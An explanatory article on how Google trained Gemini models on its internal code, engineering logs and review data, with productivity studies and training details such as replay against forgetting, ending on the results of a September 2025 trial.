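# Google's training of Gemini on its internal code and its requirements for employee AI use

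## Up to 2024: Google's codebase and the first models trained on it

In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Google was relying more on versions of Gemini, its family of large language models, that it had trained on its own private code. The Decoder wrote in *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, a summary of that report, that Google was also ranking teams by their use of Jetski, an internal coding tool, that co-founder Sergey Brin had told every Gemini engineer to use AI agents for complex tasks, and that some teams outside Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, required engineers to attend AI training.

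A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Code is text too, so a model trained on it can write code. Google had been training such models on its internal code for years before 2026. In July 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) described one that more than 10,000 of Google's developers were already using.

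### The monorepo and the life of a changelist

Google keeps most of its code in a single repository, a store of files and the history of every change to them, while many companies spread theirs over a large number of repositories. Google's engineers call this single repository, or "monorepo", google3. The 2016 article *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that in January 2015 it held about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, shared by more than 25,000 developers. On a typical workday, those developers made 16,000 changes and automated systems made another 24,000. In an average week of 2014, the changes touched some 15 million lines, roughly the length of the whole kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

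Nearly everyone at Google works on the newest version of this code, and all the other developers can see a change as soon as it is submitted. One team can therefore build directly on another team's library, and whoever changes a library can fix every program that depends on it in the same step. Over the years, the code has come to depend on other Google code. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the private systems that Google uses in place of open-source ones, including Colossus for storing files and Flume for processing data.

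The tools are also Google's own. Engineers write code in Cider, an online editor whose current form, Cider V, is a variant of Microsoft's VS Code. Their unfinished work is stored in a cloud workspace that keeps a snapshot of a file each time it is saved, typically every 30 seconds. They review one another's work in a tool named Critique. Each review covers a changelist, or CL, which is a proposed set of changes to one or more files with a single purpose.

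Suppose an engineer finds that a travel page shows prices in the wrong currency. She opens the files in Cider, corrects them, builds the program and runs its tests. Then she uploads the edits to Critique as a changelist, and automatic analysers check it for style faults and common mistakes. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs describe the steps that follow in *Critique*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering. She sends the changelist to a colleague, who comments on particular lines, pointing out problems such as a misleading name or a value that might be empty. She edits the code or argues back, clicks "Done" on each comment she has dealt with, and uploads a new snapshot, sometimes over several rounds. When her colleague is satisfied, he marks the changelist "LGTM", for "looks good to me". The people who own that part of the codebase also have a say, and a final batch of automated checks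 has to pass before the change enters the monorepo. At least one other developer must review every change, and tens of thousands of changes go through the process every day, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024), a paper on another of Google's review tools.

Google's monorepo holds the finished code. Its logs, which Google later used as training data, record unfinished versions, failed builds, reviewers' objections and the edits that resolved them.

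### Why a model trained on public code stumbles

A model that has seen only public code can write perfectly good Python and still be wrong inside the monorepo. Take an invented case. Our engineer asks for a function that fetches today's exchange rate. A publicly trained model might begin with a popular open-source package:

```
import requests
```

Her team's code would never do it that way. It would go through an internal library, and the line might read:

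```
from google3.travel.rates import rates_client
```

Even the right import is only half of the job. Next to the code lies a build file, which tells the build system what each program depends on, and the engineer has to add an entry there as well:

```
deps = ["//travel/rates:rates_client"]
```

The build fails without this line. This library's name and path appear nowhere on the public web, so training on more public data would not help. The model can guess the form of such a line from similar public projects, but the path it guesses will not exist.

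A capable model can often write working code by copying the pattern in neighbouring files and using a few error messages, but it needs more attempts than a model trained on the codebase. Kini and colleagues reported that when Google compared ordinary Gemini in 2025 with Gemini for Google, a version trained on its internal engineering data, the ordinary model needed significantly more turns to get internal build rules and imports right.

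### Tokens, training stages, agents and A/B tests

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. `import` may be a single token, while an unusual name such as `rates_client` takes several. In the most common form of training, the model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns much of what was in the text, including which libraries exist and how people call them.

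Developers of large models now train them in three stages. The first, pretraining, uses most of the data, which is general text and public code. In mid-training, developers add selected material late in pretraining or just after it. Post-training then uses examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request paired with a good answer. "Fine-tuning" is a looser term for training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A company can add its private code at any of these points. Google's first code models were small and specialised, and the company trained them on internal data from early on.

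A coding agent is a model that plans, edits files, runs tests, reads errors and corrects itself over many steps. Google's tools from 2022 to 2024 only suggested edits for an engineer to accept or reject.

Google often runs A/B tests on its own staff to find out whether such a tool helps. It randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the tool, or to either have the tool or go without it, and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the tool rather than from the kind of person who likes new tools.

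### Completing the line: the model of 2022

The model that Tabachnyk and Nikolov described in 2022 had about 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Its developers kept it small so that suggestions would appear before the engineer had typed the line. They trained it on code from the monorepo in eight programming languages. They hid the rest of a line and some of the lines after it, and had the model fill the gap using the surrounding code, so that each example resembled a file somebody was still writing. In use, the model read 1,000 to 2,000 tokens around the cursor and suggested a completion in grey text.

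Google's monorepo keeps changing after a model is trained, so the next line may depend on code the model has never seen. Google therefore paired the model with a rule-based engine that has access to the full repository and can check whether a function exists and takes the arguments given to it. In Go, about 8% of the model's suggestions would not have compiled, and the engine caught 80% of those. Over the first six weeks with the check, engineers' acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose 1.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold in languages without it. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume that trust explains the difference.

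Engineers accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and 34% of longer ones. The accepted suggestions made up about 3% of new code, measured in characters. Over three months, developers with single-line completion took 6% less time between one build or test and the next than a control group. That result holds at the 90% confidence level, which is looser than the usual 95%. The post originally also reported that engineers switched less between tasks, but Google removed that claim six weeks after publication because it could not confirm it with statistical significance.

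The control group had no such completion, so the 6% is the effect of the whole feature. Nobody can tell from this comparison how much of it came from training on Google's code rather than on code in general. Tabachnyk and Nikolov do say that the model benefited strongly from the quality of the monorepo, which style guides and reviews maintain.

### Learning from edits and reviews: 2023

*Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) describes DIDACT (Dynamic Integrated Developer ACTivity), a method for training models on the process of developing code, using logs from Google's engineering tools. That process includes steps that a finished file in the monorepo doesn't show, such as failed builds and a reviewer's request for a clearer name.

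Every training example combined a state, such as a code file; an intent, such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment; and an action, which was the developer's response. This common format let a single model learn to repair builds, rename variables, predict comments and answer them. Because the actions used a compact notation, the model could express renaming a variable in dozens of places as one step.

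The model could also take a developer's recent edits into account. If a developer deletes a parameter from a function but leaves it in the documentation, the model cannot tell from the file alone which of the two is the mistake. Given the edit history, it removed the leftover mention and then updated the line of code that still used the parameter. Starting from a blank file, it predicted one edit after another, first producing a basic working program and then adding features. Maniatis and Tarlow saw this as a first step towards a general-purpose assistant, and it was one of the earlier signs at Google of the agents that came later. As evidence of usefulness, they cited "enthusiastic feedback from thousands of internal developers" on three tools, but gave no measurements of time saved or errors avoided.

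By far the best documented of the three drafted the edits that reviewers' comments called for. In *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues (2024) trained the underlying model on more than three billion examples of development work, about 60 million of them from code review, and then fine-tuned it on comments that human reviewers had attached to particular lines. In one example from the paper, a reviewer wants the code's author to make sure that a pointer is not null (that it points to something) before the code writes to it. The training program inserts this remark into the file as an ordinary programmer's comment, just above the line in question, and puts a task description at the top: "Please fix the code-review comments." The model has to learn to produce the change the author actually made, which wrapped the line in an `if`.

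Some review comments made poor training data because they started an argument, and the edit that followed such a comment may have little to do with it. When the team kept only comments to which the code's author had replied only "Done", the share of test comments for which the model found the right edit rose by more than 20%. The team also had to filter the model's output. The model sometimes resolved a comment by adding a note that promised to make the change later, and users gave these edits a thumbs down.

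The system showed an edit only if the model gave it a high enough probability. The team could set this threshold so that a chosen share of the edits shown would be correct on past reviews. They began with a target of 70% and found that users were no less satisfied at 50%. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reported that at the 50% setting the model addressed 52% of comments in offline tests, meaning that it suggested an edit for about half of the comments and about half of those edits were correct.

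The number fell further in daily use. The first version ran for three months with half of Google's engineers. The second went to all of them and also showed the draft edit to the reviewer, who could discard it before the author saw it. With this check in place, the team lowered the threshold again, to 40%.

| Share of all reviewers' comments | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model had an edit to offer | 34.3% | 49.0% |
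| Reviewer let the edit through | no such step | 33.1% |
| Author opened the edit in full | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Author applied the edit | 4.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the gain from 4.9% to 7.5% seems to have come from reviewers and changes to the interface rather than from the model. Reviewers rejected the poor edits, and some reworded their comments until the right edit appeared. Authors now saw a small preview of the edit beside the comment, where before they had to click a button to see any of it. Frömmgen and colleagues projected that the tool would save hundreds of thousands of engineer hours a year, since authors spend about an hour of active work on each changelist between sending it for review and submitting it, and 7.5% of the tens of millions of comments Google's reviewers leave each year is a large number. The team acknowledged that it used the acceptance rate as a stand-in for productivity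 because it is easier to measure.

### Goose and the measurements of 2024

By early 2024 Google had begun to move from small special-purpose models to Gemini. In February Hugh Langley of Business Insider used leaked documents to report on an internal model named Goose, in *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose' to help employees write* (Langley, 2024). The documents he quoted describe Goose as a "descendant of Gemini", "trained on the sum total of 25 years of engineering expertise at Google". It could answer questions about Google's own technologies, write code that used them, and edit code from plain-English instructions. It could take in 28,000 tokens at a time, at least fourteen times as many as the completion model of 2022.

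The phrase about 25 years is a slogan that doesn't specify which data Google used or at what stage of training. The documents that Langley described contain no test results, and he could not tell whether Goose was fully working yet. Google did not respond to his request for comment. Still, Google was likely adapting a Gemini model to its internal code more than two years before the reports of April 2026. Its engineers said as much publicly in June 2024, when Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) wrote in *AI in software engineering at Google* that they were "doubling down" on Gemini models infused with the DIDACT data.

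Their post also reported that engineers now accepted 37% of completions and used AI edits to address more than 8% of review comments. Completion accounted for 50% of code characters, up from about 3% two years earlier. That share is accepted characters divided by accepted plus hand-typed characters, so it excludes pasted code, and programmers paste a lot. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share for March 2025 was 70.6% without pasted code and 28.7% with most of it included. In October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated "more than a quarter" of new code, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. Because the share depends so heavily on whether pasted code is counted, his figure does not necessarily mean the share had fallen from 50%.

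In the summer of 2024 Google ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helped engineers get more done, which these shares don't measure. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which recruited 96 of the company's full-time software engineers, all with at least a year at Google and a good command of the language C++. A randomly chosen half worked with three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edits code on a typed instruction. The other half worked with these features off. Everyone had to turn the same unfamiliar changelist, of ten files and 474 lines, into a service that logs messages from a made-up product, and update the build file and tests to match. The researchers timed each engineer up to their last action in the editor and counted the task as done when all tests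 passed.

Ninety-three of the 96 finished. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114. A direct comparison of the two groups, on a logarithmic scale that tames the very long times, gave a p-value of 0.038: if the tools made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in about 4 trials out of 100. (The two logarithmic means printed beside this test point the other way, and look to have changed places; the averages in minutes and the rest of the analysis agree that the AI group was faster.)

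With so few people, random assignment left the groups uneven. In the AI group, 44% spent five or more hours a day on code, against 28% of the others, and such engineers were quicker at the task with or without AI. Paradis and colleagues therefore adjusted for coding hours, seniority and earlier use of AI tools. The adjusted estimate was −0.24 on the logarithmic scale, which means the AI group took about 21% less time (1 − e<sup>−0.24</sup> ≈ 0.21). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.51 to 0.03, or from 40% less time to 3% more, and the p-value was 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

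"About 21% faster" is thus a fair best guess, but the trial was too small to support anything more exact. The figure is well below the 56% that an earlier trial found for GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, among programmers hired through a freelancing site. The researchers were also testing their own employer's tools, a risk they acknowledged. The features were already available to everyone at Google, so some of the control group had to work without help they were used to, which may have slowed them down.

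A much larger study from the same year examined ordinary work with Transform Code, a feature in Google's editor that changes selected code according to a typed instruction. The feature runs on Gemini models further trained on internal code. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who did not, before and after adoption, and adjusted for role, seniority and the kind of code they worked on. Those who adopted it submitted 17.5% more changelists a month than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval: 15.9% to 19.0%). Active coding time per changelist did not change significantly.

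The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but developers chose whether and when to use the feature rather than being assigned to it. The two groups had moved in parallel in the months before adoption, which is evidence against the simplest objection, that keener engineers were already pulling ahead. The gain was largest in the first two months and smaller afterwards, which Tabachnyk and colleagues suggest may be due to the excitement of a new tool. A similar pattern would appear if engineers tend to try a coding feature in a month when they happen to have a lot of code to write, and a check on earlier months would not detect that.

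## 2025: How Gemini for Google was trained on internal engineering data

The model behind Transform Code was Gemini for Google, or GfG. Kini and colleagues reported in May 2026 that they took a version of Gemini from before the end of its pretraining and continued training it on about a trillion tokens of internal engineering data, mixed with some general data. They then fine-tuned it on examples of engineers' requests and good answers.

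The researchers intended Gemini for Google to change existing code on request, answer questions about Google's internal systems, and complete code as an engineer types. They trained a fast version, suited to code completion, from Gemini Flash and a slower one from Gemini Pro for harder work such as refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The researchers all worked at Google at the time. Google keeps the data confidential, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training or examine the data.

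### Why train at all?

A company can give a language model access to private code without training the model on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the codebase for passages relevant to the engineer's request and adds them to the model's prompt. Google sells a product that works this way. According to Google's *Code Customization with Gemini Code Assist Enterprise*, a tutorial for outside customers, the product indexes a customer's private code, but this indexing does not allow Gemini to train broadly on the code.

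Google went further for its own engineers by training Gemini on internal engineering data. Kini and colleagues call the results of retrieval mixed, because they depend on whether the search finds the right passages and on how the prompt presents them. Retrieval has one clear advantage in a codebase that changes all day, because an index can include that morning's changelists, while a model's training data stop at some date. A company can use both methods, since an agent built on a specially trained model can still search the code.

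A cheaper form of training is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of those parameters sit in large matrices, or tables of numbers. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

With d = 4,096 and r = 16, this method trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the roughly 16.8 million that full training would adjust. Kini and colleagues argue that such a small correction cannot hold what a model can learn from a trillion tokens, and they adjusted all of the model's parameters.

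They rejected training a new model from scratch because it would have taken too much computing power and time. They did not try models whose parameters other companies have published, because those models did not fit Google's training systems and Google has strict rules about where its internal code may go.

The team did not test these reasons. It did not compare GfG with retrieval, LoRA or a model trained from scratch. In September 2025 it compared GfG with ordinary Gemini in an experiment with 29,000 developers, but Google cannot tell from that experiment whether ordinary Gemini with a very good search tool would have done as well for less money.

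### Six kinds of internal data

Google's engineering logs go back decades, according to Maniatis and Tarlow, and the GfG corpus uses far more of them than the company's earlier models did. Kini and colleagues sort the corpus into six kinds of data and give a sample mixture, which they describe as illustrative, so the real shares may differ.

| Kind of data | What it contains | Share of sample mixture |
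|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Code written by Google's developers, as single files and groups of files | 25% |
| Activity timelines | The tools engineers used, what they searched for and which documents they opened | 23% |
| Issues and fixes | Broken builds, failed tests, bugs and style violations, with the edits that fixed them | 22% |
| Change generation | Changelists with their descriptions, and reviewers' comments with the edits that followed | 20% |
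| Knowledge | Technical documentation, design documents and an internal question-and-answer site | 5% |
| Logs and performance | Records of running services, and edits that made code more efficient | 5% |

Code itself makes up only a quarter of this mixture. Another 65% is timelines, fixes and changes, which record how engineers arrived at the code. The size of the corpus also suggests that most of it is not the code itself. At roughly ten tokens per line, the two billion lines in the monorepo in 2015 would come to 20 billion tokens, a fiftieth of a trillion. Even if the monorepo has grown several times larger since then, a single copy would fill only a small part of the corpus.

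An activity timeline records the steps in a stretch of someone's work. For example, an engineer might open a bug report about wrong prices, search the codebase for "exchange rate", read a library's documentation page, edit two files and run the tests. The training program joins the text of these steps in order, with the code edits written as diffs (lists of the lines added and removed), until the example fills the model's training window. It builds other long examples from the series of changelists that developers submitted to finish one large task. The model can learn from such records which document people consult before they change a given system, information that appears nowhere in the code.

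The logs and performance data connect code with what happens when it runs. Some come from Dapper, a Google system that follows a single request from server to server and records how long each step takes. The team also collected changes that engineers had made to save processing time or memory, and paired each one with the wasteful pattern it removed.

Public data of this kind are hard to find. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mixture that NVIDIA researchers assembled from open sources. They gathered 217 billion tokens from pull requests, the public counterpart of changelists, but only 6.5 billion, or 1.2% of the mixture, from build, test and system logs. Public repositories also seldom hold the half-finished versions that Google's workspaces save.

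### From raw record to training example

Raw logs are of little use to a model until somebody turns them into a question and an answer. For a review comment, Google's record has three parts: the code as the reviewer saw it, the comment, and the code after the author dealt with it. Suppose that the engineer fixing the travel page has written these two lines:

```
rate = rates_client.get(currency)
return price * rate
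```

Her reviewer attaches a comment to the second line: "What if we have no rate for this currency?" She adds a check, replies "Done" and uploads a new snapshot. In the format of Frömmgen and colleagues, the input is:

```
# Task: Fix the code-review comments.
rate = rates_client.get(currency)
# What if we have no rate for this currency?
return price * rate
```

The training program then compares the old snapshot with the new one, and the difference is the target, the text that the model has to produce:

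```
 rate = rates_client.get(currency)
+if rate is None:
+    raise MissingRateError(currency)
 return price * rate
```

The plus signs mark the added lines. A real file is often too long for the model's context window, and the program then drops the lines furthest from the comment. The examples don't need to be labeled by hand, because the reviewer and the author produced both halves during their normal work.

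Build failures need one more step, since no one writes down which edit fixed the build. The editor's snapshots and the build logs make it possible to work this out. Johnston and Tang (2024), in *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, call the stretch from the first failure to the next success a "resolution session". Say the engineer imports `rates_client` but forgets the entry in the build file:

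| Snapshot | State of the build file | Build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No entry, and no import in the code yet | Succeeds |
| 2 | No entry, but the code now imports the library | Fails: library not found |
| 3 | Entry added with a misspelt path | Fails: no such path |
| 4 | Path corrected | Not run |
| 5 | No further change | Succeeds |

The input is the code at snapshot 2 with the error message from that build. The target is the difference between snapshots 2 and 5:

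```
-deps = []
+deps = ["//travel/rates:rates_client"]
```

The program compares only the start and end of the session, so the target includes the repair but not the misspelt path. The comparison can also pick up noise, because if she had reworded an unrelated message between snapshots 2 and 5, the target would include that edit too. Kini and colleagues say that the method yields millions of examples without manual labelling.

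There is good evidence that examples of this kind are useful. Johnston and Tang fine-tuned an earlier, smaller model on resolution sessions. For 11 weeks, it offered repairs to a randomly chosen half of Google's developers. Those developers submitted about 2% more changelists than the other half, a statistically significant difference. The researchers detected no rise in the number of changes that had to be undone.

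### Counting only the change

Both examples fit DIDACT's pattern of state, intent and action, here as the original code C, an instruction I (which can also be a changelist's description) and the diff Δ that the engineer produced. The model has to give that diff a high probability:

P(Δ | C, I)

The bar means "given". The model still works one token at a time, so if the diff consists of the tokens δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub> and so on, its probability is a product:

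P(Δ | C, I) = P(δ<sub>1</sub> | C, I) × P(δ<sub>2</sub> | C, I, δ<sub>1</sub>) × P(δ<sub>3</sub> | C, I, δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub>) × …

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Ordinary pretraining counts every token in the text. Here the team masked the input, so the model reads the original code and the instruction, but only the modified tokens count toward the loss.

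If a file has 3,000 tokens and its correction has 30, then without masking, 99% of the terms in the loss would measure how well the model predicts the file, which it is always given as input when it does this job. The correction would contribute very little. The file also contains the mistake, so a model trained to predict all of its tokens would be learning to write code that a reviewer rejected or that failed to compile.

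Kini and colleagues don't report how much masking helped, but Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of a related use of masking. Their data included records of coding agents at work, in which the agent's steps alternate with the output of the tools it ran. They trained one model on everything and another with the tool output masked, then fine-tuned both in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports from open-source projects, the model trained with masking solved 37.8% of the problems and the model trained without it solved 27.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is much larger than the one or two points that the researchers attribute to chance.

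### Filling in the middle

Code completion requires a different format. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, but it has to use the code both above and below the cursor. For example, the line that imports `rates_client` belongs near the top of the file, and the function that uses it comes further down, so the model can't infer which library the file needs from the code above the cursor alone.

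Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI solved this by rearranging the training text, in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022). They cut a document at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, put a special marker in front of each piece, and moved the middle to the end. The model still predicts from left to right, but it has read the function that calls `rates_client` before it reaches the missing import. In use, the editor supplies the prefix and suffix, and the model writes the middle until it produces an end token.

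The researchers trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, once with half of the documents rearranged and once with none. The two sets did equally well at ordinary left-to-right prediction of text and code. Fine-tuning could add the skill later, but reaching a similar level took much more computing, which is a reason to teach it during a large training stage, as Google did with GfG.

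Google uses three layouts. Some files stay as they are, others are ordered prefix, suffix, middle, and the rest start with the suffix, followed by the prefix, which runs straight on into the middle. The third layout suits an editor because a model can store its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. When the engineer types another character, the prefix grows at its end and the stored calculations for the suffix remain valid. If the prefix came first, the new character would shift the suffix and the model would have to process it again.

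Kini and colleagues also put several files into one training example, each under its path in the monorepo, some whole and some rearranged. The code missing from one file can then depend on a definition in another, as most code at Google does.

Bavarian and colleagues masked only the markers, and only in some runs. They counted the loss on all three pieces because early experiments suggested that left-to-right ability would otherwise suffer. This fits with Google's reasons for masking in the other format. The prefix and suffix of a finished file are good code that the model should learn to write, whereas the input to a repair is code that somebody had to fix.

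### What the model forgot

The team first tried continuing to train the fully pretrained Gemini on internal data. The resulting model was very good at working on Google's existing code but much worse at general programming and reasoning. This loss of older skills is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training changes the same parameters that hold those skills, and nothing in the new data preserves them.

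For the second attempt, the team instead started from an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the model from before the last phase of pretraining, and mixed some of Gemini's original training data in with the internal data. Kini and colleagues tested both models on general tasks unrelated to Google's codebase. The scores below are the percentage of problems solved on the first try, and the last two columns divide each model's score by that of ordinary Gemini.

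| Task | Ordinary Gemini | Continued pretraining | Mid-training with replay | Kept by continued pretraining | Kept by mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 45.8 | 11.9 | 39.0 | 26% | 85% |
| Code from plain-English requests | 74.6 | 36.3 | 70.3 | 49% | 94% |
| Competitive programming | 16.6 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 8% | 72% |

The first model had lost about half of Gemini's ability to write code from a plain request and nearly all of its ability at programming contests. The second avoided between 70% and 89% of these losses, depending on the task, but its contest score was still more than a quarter below Gemini's. Kini and colleagues do not say whether these scores are from before or after post-training, but the finished GfG did about as well as ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro on most public coding benchmarks.

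The team changed the starting point and the data together, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. They also don't give the share of replayed data or the exact point where they branched off. Experiments elsewhere provide some of the missing information.

The case for replay follows from the arithmetic of a training step. Let J<sub>G</sub> be the loss on general data and J<sub>N</sub> the loss on the new data. The gradient of a loss, written ∇J, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest, so a training step on new data moves the parameters against ∇J<sub>N</sub>, by an amount set by the learning rate η. To a first approximation, the general loss then changes by

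−η ∇J<sub>G</sub> · ∇J<sub>N</sub>

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the general loss falls too. If they conflict, it rises, and the model forgets. Now let a share r of each batch be replayed general data. The change becomes

−η [(1 − r) ∇J<sub>G</sub> · ∇J<sub>N</sub> + r ‖∇J<sub>G</sub>‖²]

The second term in the brackets is a square, so it can only lower the general loss. Replay therefore counteracts forgetting at every step, and its effect is strongest when the model has drifted furthest and the general gradient is large.

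Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tried this on small models trained on general web text. One model trained on a mixture with 20% code from an early point onwards. Another trained only on web text for about two thirds of its training and only on code after that. After both had the same fine-tuning on Python, the model trained on the mixture was better at Python (a loss of 2.13 against 2.22, for models of 160 million parameters), although it had seen only about half as much code. It had also kept more of its general ability (a loss of 5.08 against 5.37).

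That comparison has the same weakness as Google's, since the two models differed in both mixture and timing. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the two separately. A mixture with 80% code gave the best results on code when it was introduced early in pretraining. When it was introduced late, it did substantially worse than a mixture with 10% code. The models in this test had only 70 and 160 million parameters, far fewer than Gemini, but the result supports both of Google's changes, since models do worse when a large amount of specialised text is suddenly added late in pretraining.

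One likely reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining so that the model settles. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on adapting language models to law, says that openly released models barely absorb a large body of new material at this low final rate, but that raising the rate again can damage what they have already learned. An earlier checkpoint still has a higher rate, so the rate doesn't have to be raised as much.

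Singhal and colleagues measured how much a model forgot when it was trained further on software data. They started from a model at the end of its main pretraining and gave it 100 billion tokens of this data at three rates. At the lowest rate, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 79.7 to 78.8. At a rate five times higher, it fell to 61.7, even though a fifth of the data was replayed. But in earlier runs the lowest rate had also brought smaller gains on coding tasks. A larger model trained at a low rate with the same share of replay showed almost no forgetting after 65 billion tokens, so branching early is not always necessary, though Google was adding around fifteen times as much data.

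Replay can also reduce how much a model forgets when it is trained at a higher learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a very small model trained on English and then on Spanish. With replayed data, the model could learn Spanish at a high learning rate, and so in fewer steps, while losing less of its English.

Kini and colleagues suggest that other organisations could use their method as a blueprint. Google owns Gemini, so it has the unfinished checkpoints and the original training data, but a company that starts from somebody else's published model will usually have neither. The *LegalOne* team had no original data to replay, so it instead used texts from its own corpus that the base model could already predict easily, on the theory that they resemble what the model was trained on before. This may work well enough, but it differs from the method Google tested.

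### Choosing the mixture and routing the tokens

The team trained smaller models on different mixtures of data and used the best mixture for the full-sized models. During the main training, it kept testing intermediate checkpoints on tasks taken largely from its own product logs, such as repairing builds, writing unit tests, answering questions about code and converting 32-bit numbers to 64-bit ones. It scored the answers by how similar they were to what the engineer had done, by another model's judgement and, for repairs, by whether the code compiled and passed its tests.

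These checks exposed a fault unrelated to the choice of data. Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, so only part of the model runs for any one token. Each expert can take a limited number of tokens at a time. If the router sends it more, the surplus tokens skip that layer, and the model learns less from them. Developers therefore add a balancing rule that spreads the tokens across the experts.

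Gemini's standard rule for balancing tokens across experts suited the varied text on the web. Google's internal data are much more uniform, and the router kept sending tokens to the same few experts. Many tokens went unprocessed, and test scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the run. Kini and colleagues switched to a customised routing technique but do not describe it, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to copy the method with a mixture-of-experts model.

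### Post-training on the use of Google's own tools

After mid-training, GfG could predict diffs and fill gaps, but it still needed practice at answering requests. The team used the examples that Google had already prepared for the post-training of ordinary Gemini and added four internal sets:

- requests to change code in the Cider editor, with the model's output and the engineer's reaction to it
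- prompts and good results from an internal tool that moves old code to newer technology
- database queries with plain-English descriptions, collected from Google's software engineers
- questions and answers from the logs of internal chatbots and similar tools

When an engineer selects a function in Cider and types "add a timeout", the log records her words, the model's proposed edit and whether she accepted, rejected or rewrote it. The team uses her reaction as a measure of the edit's quality. Experts reviewed and refined the examples, and the team held some back for testing and used the rest to train the next version of the tool.

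Together, the corpus and these later examples cover much of an engineer's working day: what she typed between saves, which builds failed, what colleagues criticised, what she searched for and read, and what she asked a chatbot. Kini and colleagues describe the post-training logs as anonymised and say some examples came from employees who volunteered to check them. They don't mention such steps for the editor snapshots and activity timelines in the main corpus, or say whether engineers could keep their own records out of it. They do list privacy protocols among the reasons for not releasing the data. In an earlier description of the training data, Frömmgen and Kharatyan refer to all "unrestricted" code in the monorepo, so at least in 2023 Google left out code that only some employees may see.

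### Reasoning data that broke the tools

One set of training examples did harm. The team took old changelists and, for each one, invented a plausible sequence of thoughts, code searches and opened files that could have led a developer to the final edit. This format, which alternates reasoning with actions, is known as ReAct. The team hoped the examples would improve the model's reasoning and included them in the large training stage before post-training.

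After post-training, the model was worse at calling tools. To search the codebase, for example, an agent has to write a command in an exact format, with the tool's name and arguments in the right places, or the surrounding program cannot run it. The ReAct examples were wordy and had their own conventions. Kini and colleagues conclude that the habits the model picked up from these examples interfered with the strict syntax it was supposed to learn later. They had similar trouble when they wrote other internal data in formats they had designed themselves, and got better results with formats that were already in Gemini's pretraining data.

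This kind of damage is hard to catch early because it shows up only after the next stage of training. Singhal and colleagues found that several quick tests of a model before post-training did not reliably predict its quality afterwards, so they gave every candidate the same short round of fine-tuning before testing it.

Their results also suggest that Google's trouble came more from the form of the ReAct data than from the idea of showing a model how agents work. Real records of coding agents made up 10% of their mixture, written in the same template used in post-training. The model trained on this mixture solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified after full fine-tuning, compared with 60.5% when the agents' records were left out and 59.7% with no mid-training. Most of the gain came from those records, while pull requests, repositories and logs added little. But that other data came from public projects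 much like those in the benchmark and in the model's earlier training. Google's corpus had more to add, because ordinary Gemini had never been trained on the monorepo. Kini and colleagues left agent-generated data out of their account, so it is unknown whether Google has since begun to train GfG on the logs of its own coding agents.

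## September 2025: What the internal training changed in tests and daily work

In September 2025, Google tested Gemini for Google (GfG) against ordinary Gemini with 29,000 of its developers. Kini and colleagues randomly gave each developer one of the two models without saying which. The developers mostly used it as a coding agent inside their editor. The researchers tested Pro and Flash versions, but Pro accounted for 97% of use, so the results mainly compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with the GfG model built from it. The results cover seven full working days.

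| Measure | Change with GfG |
|---|---|
| Iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Time per turn | −8.9% |
| Share of suggested blocks of code that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Share of suggested lines that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Submitted changes made with the agent's help | +11% to +14% |
| Share of accepted code that survived | +16.8% |

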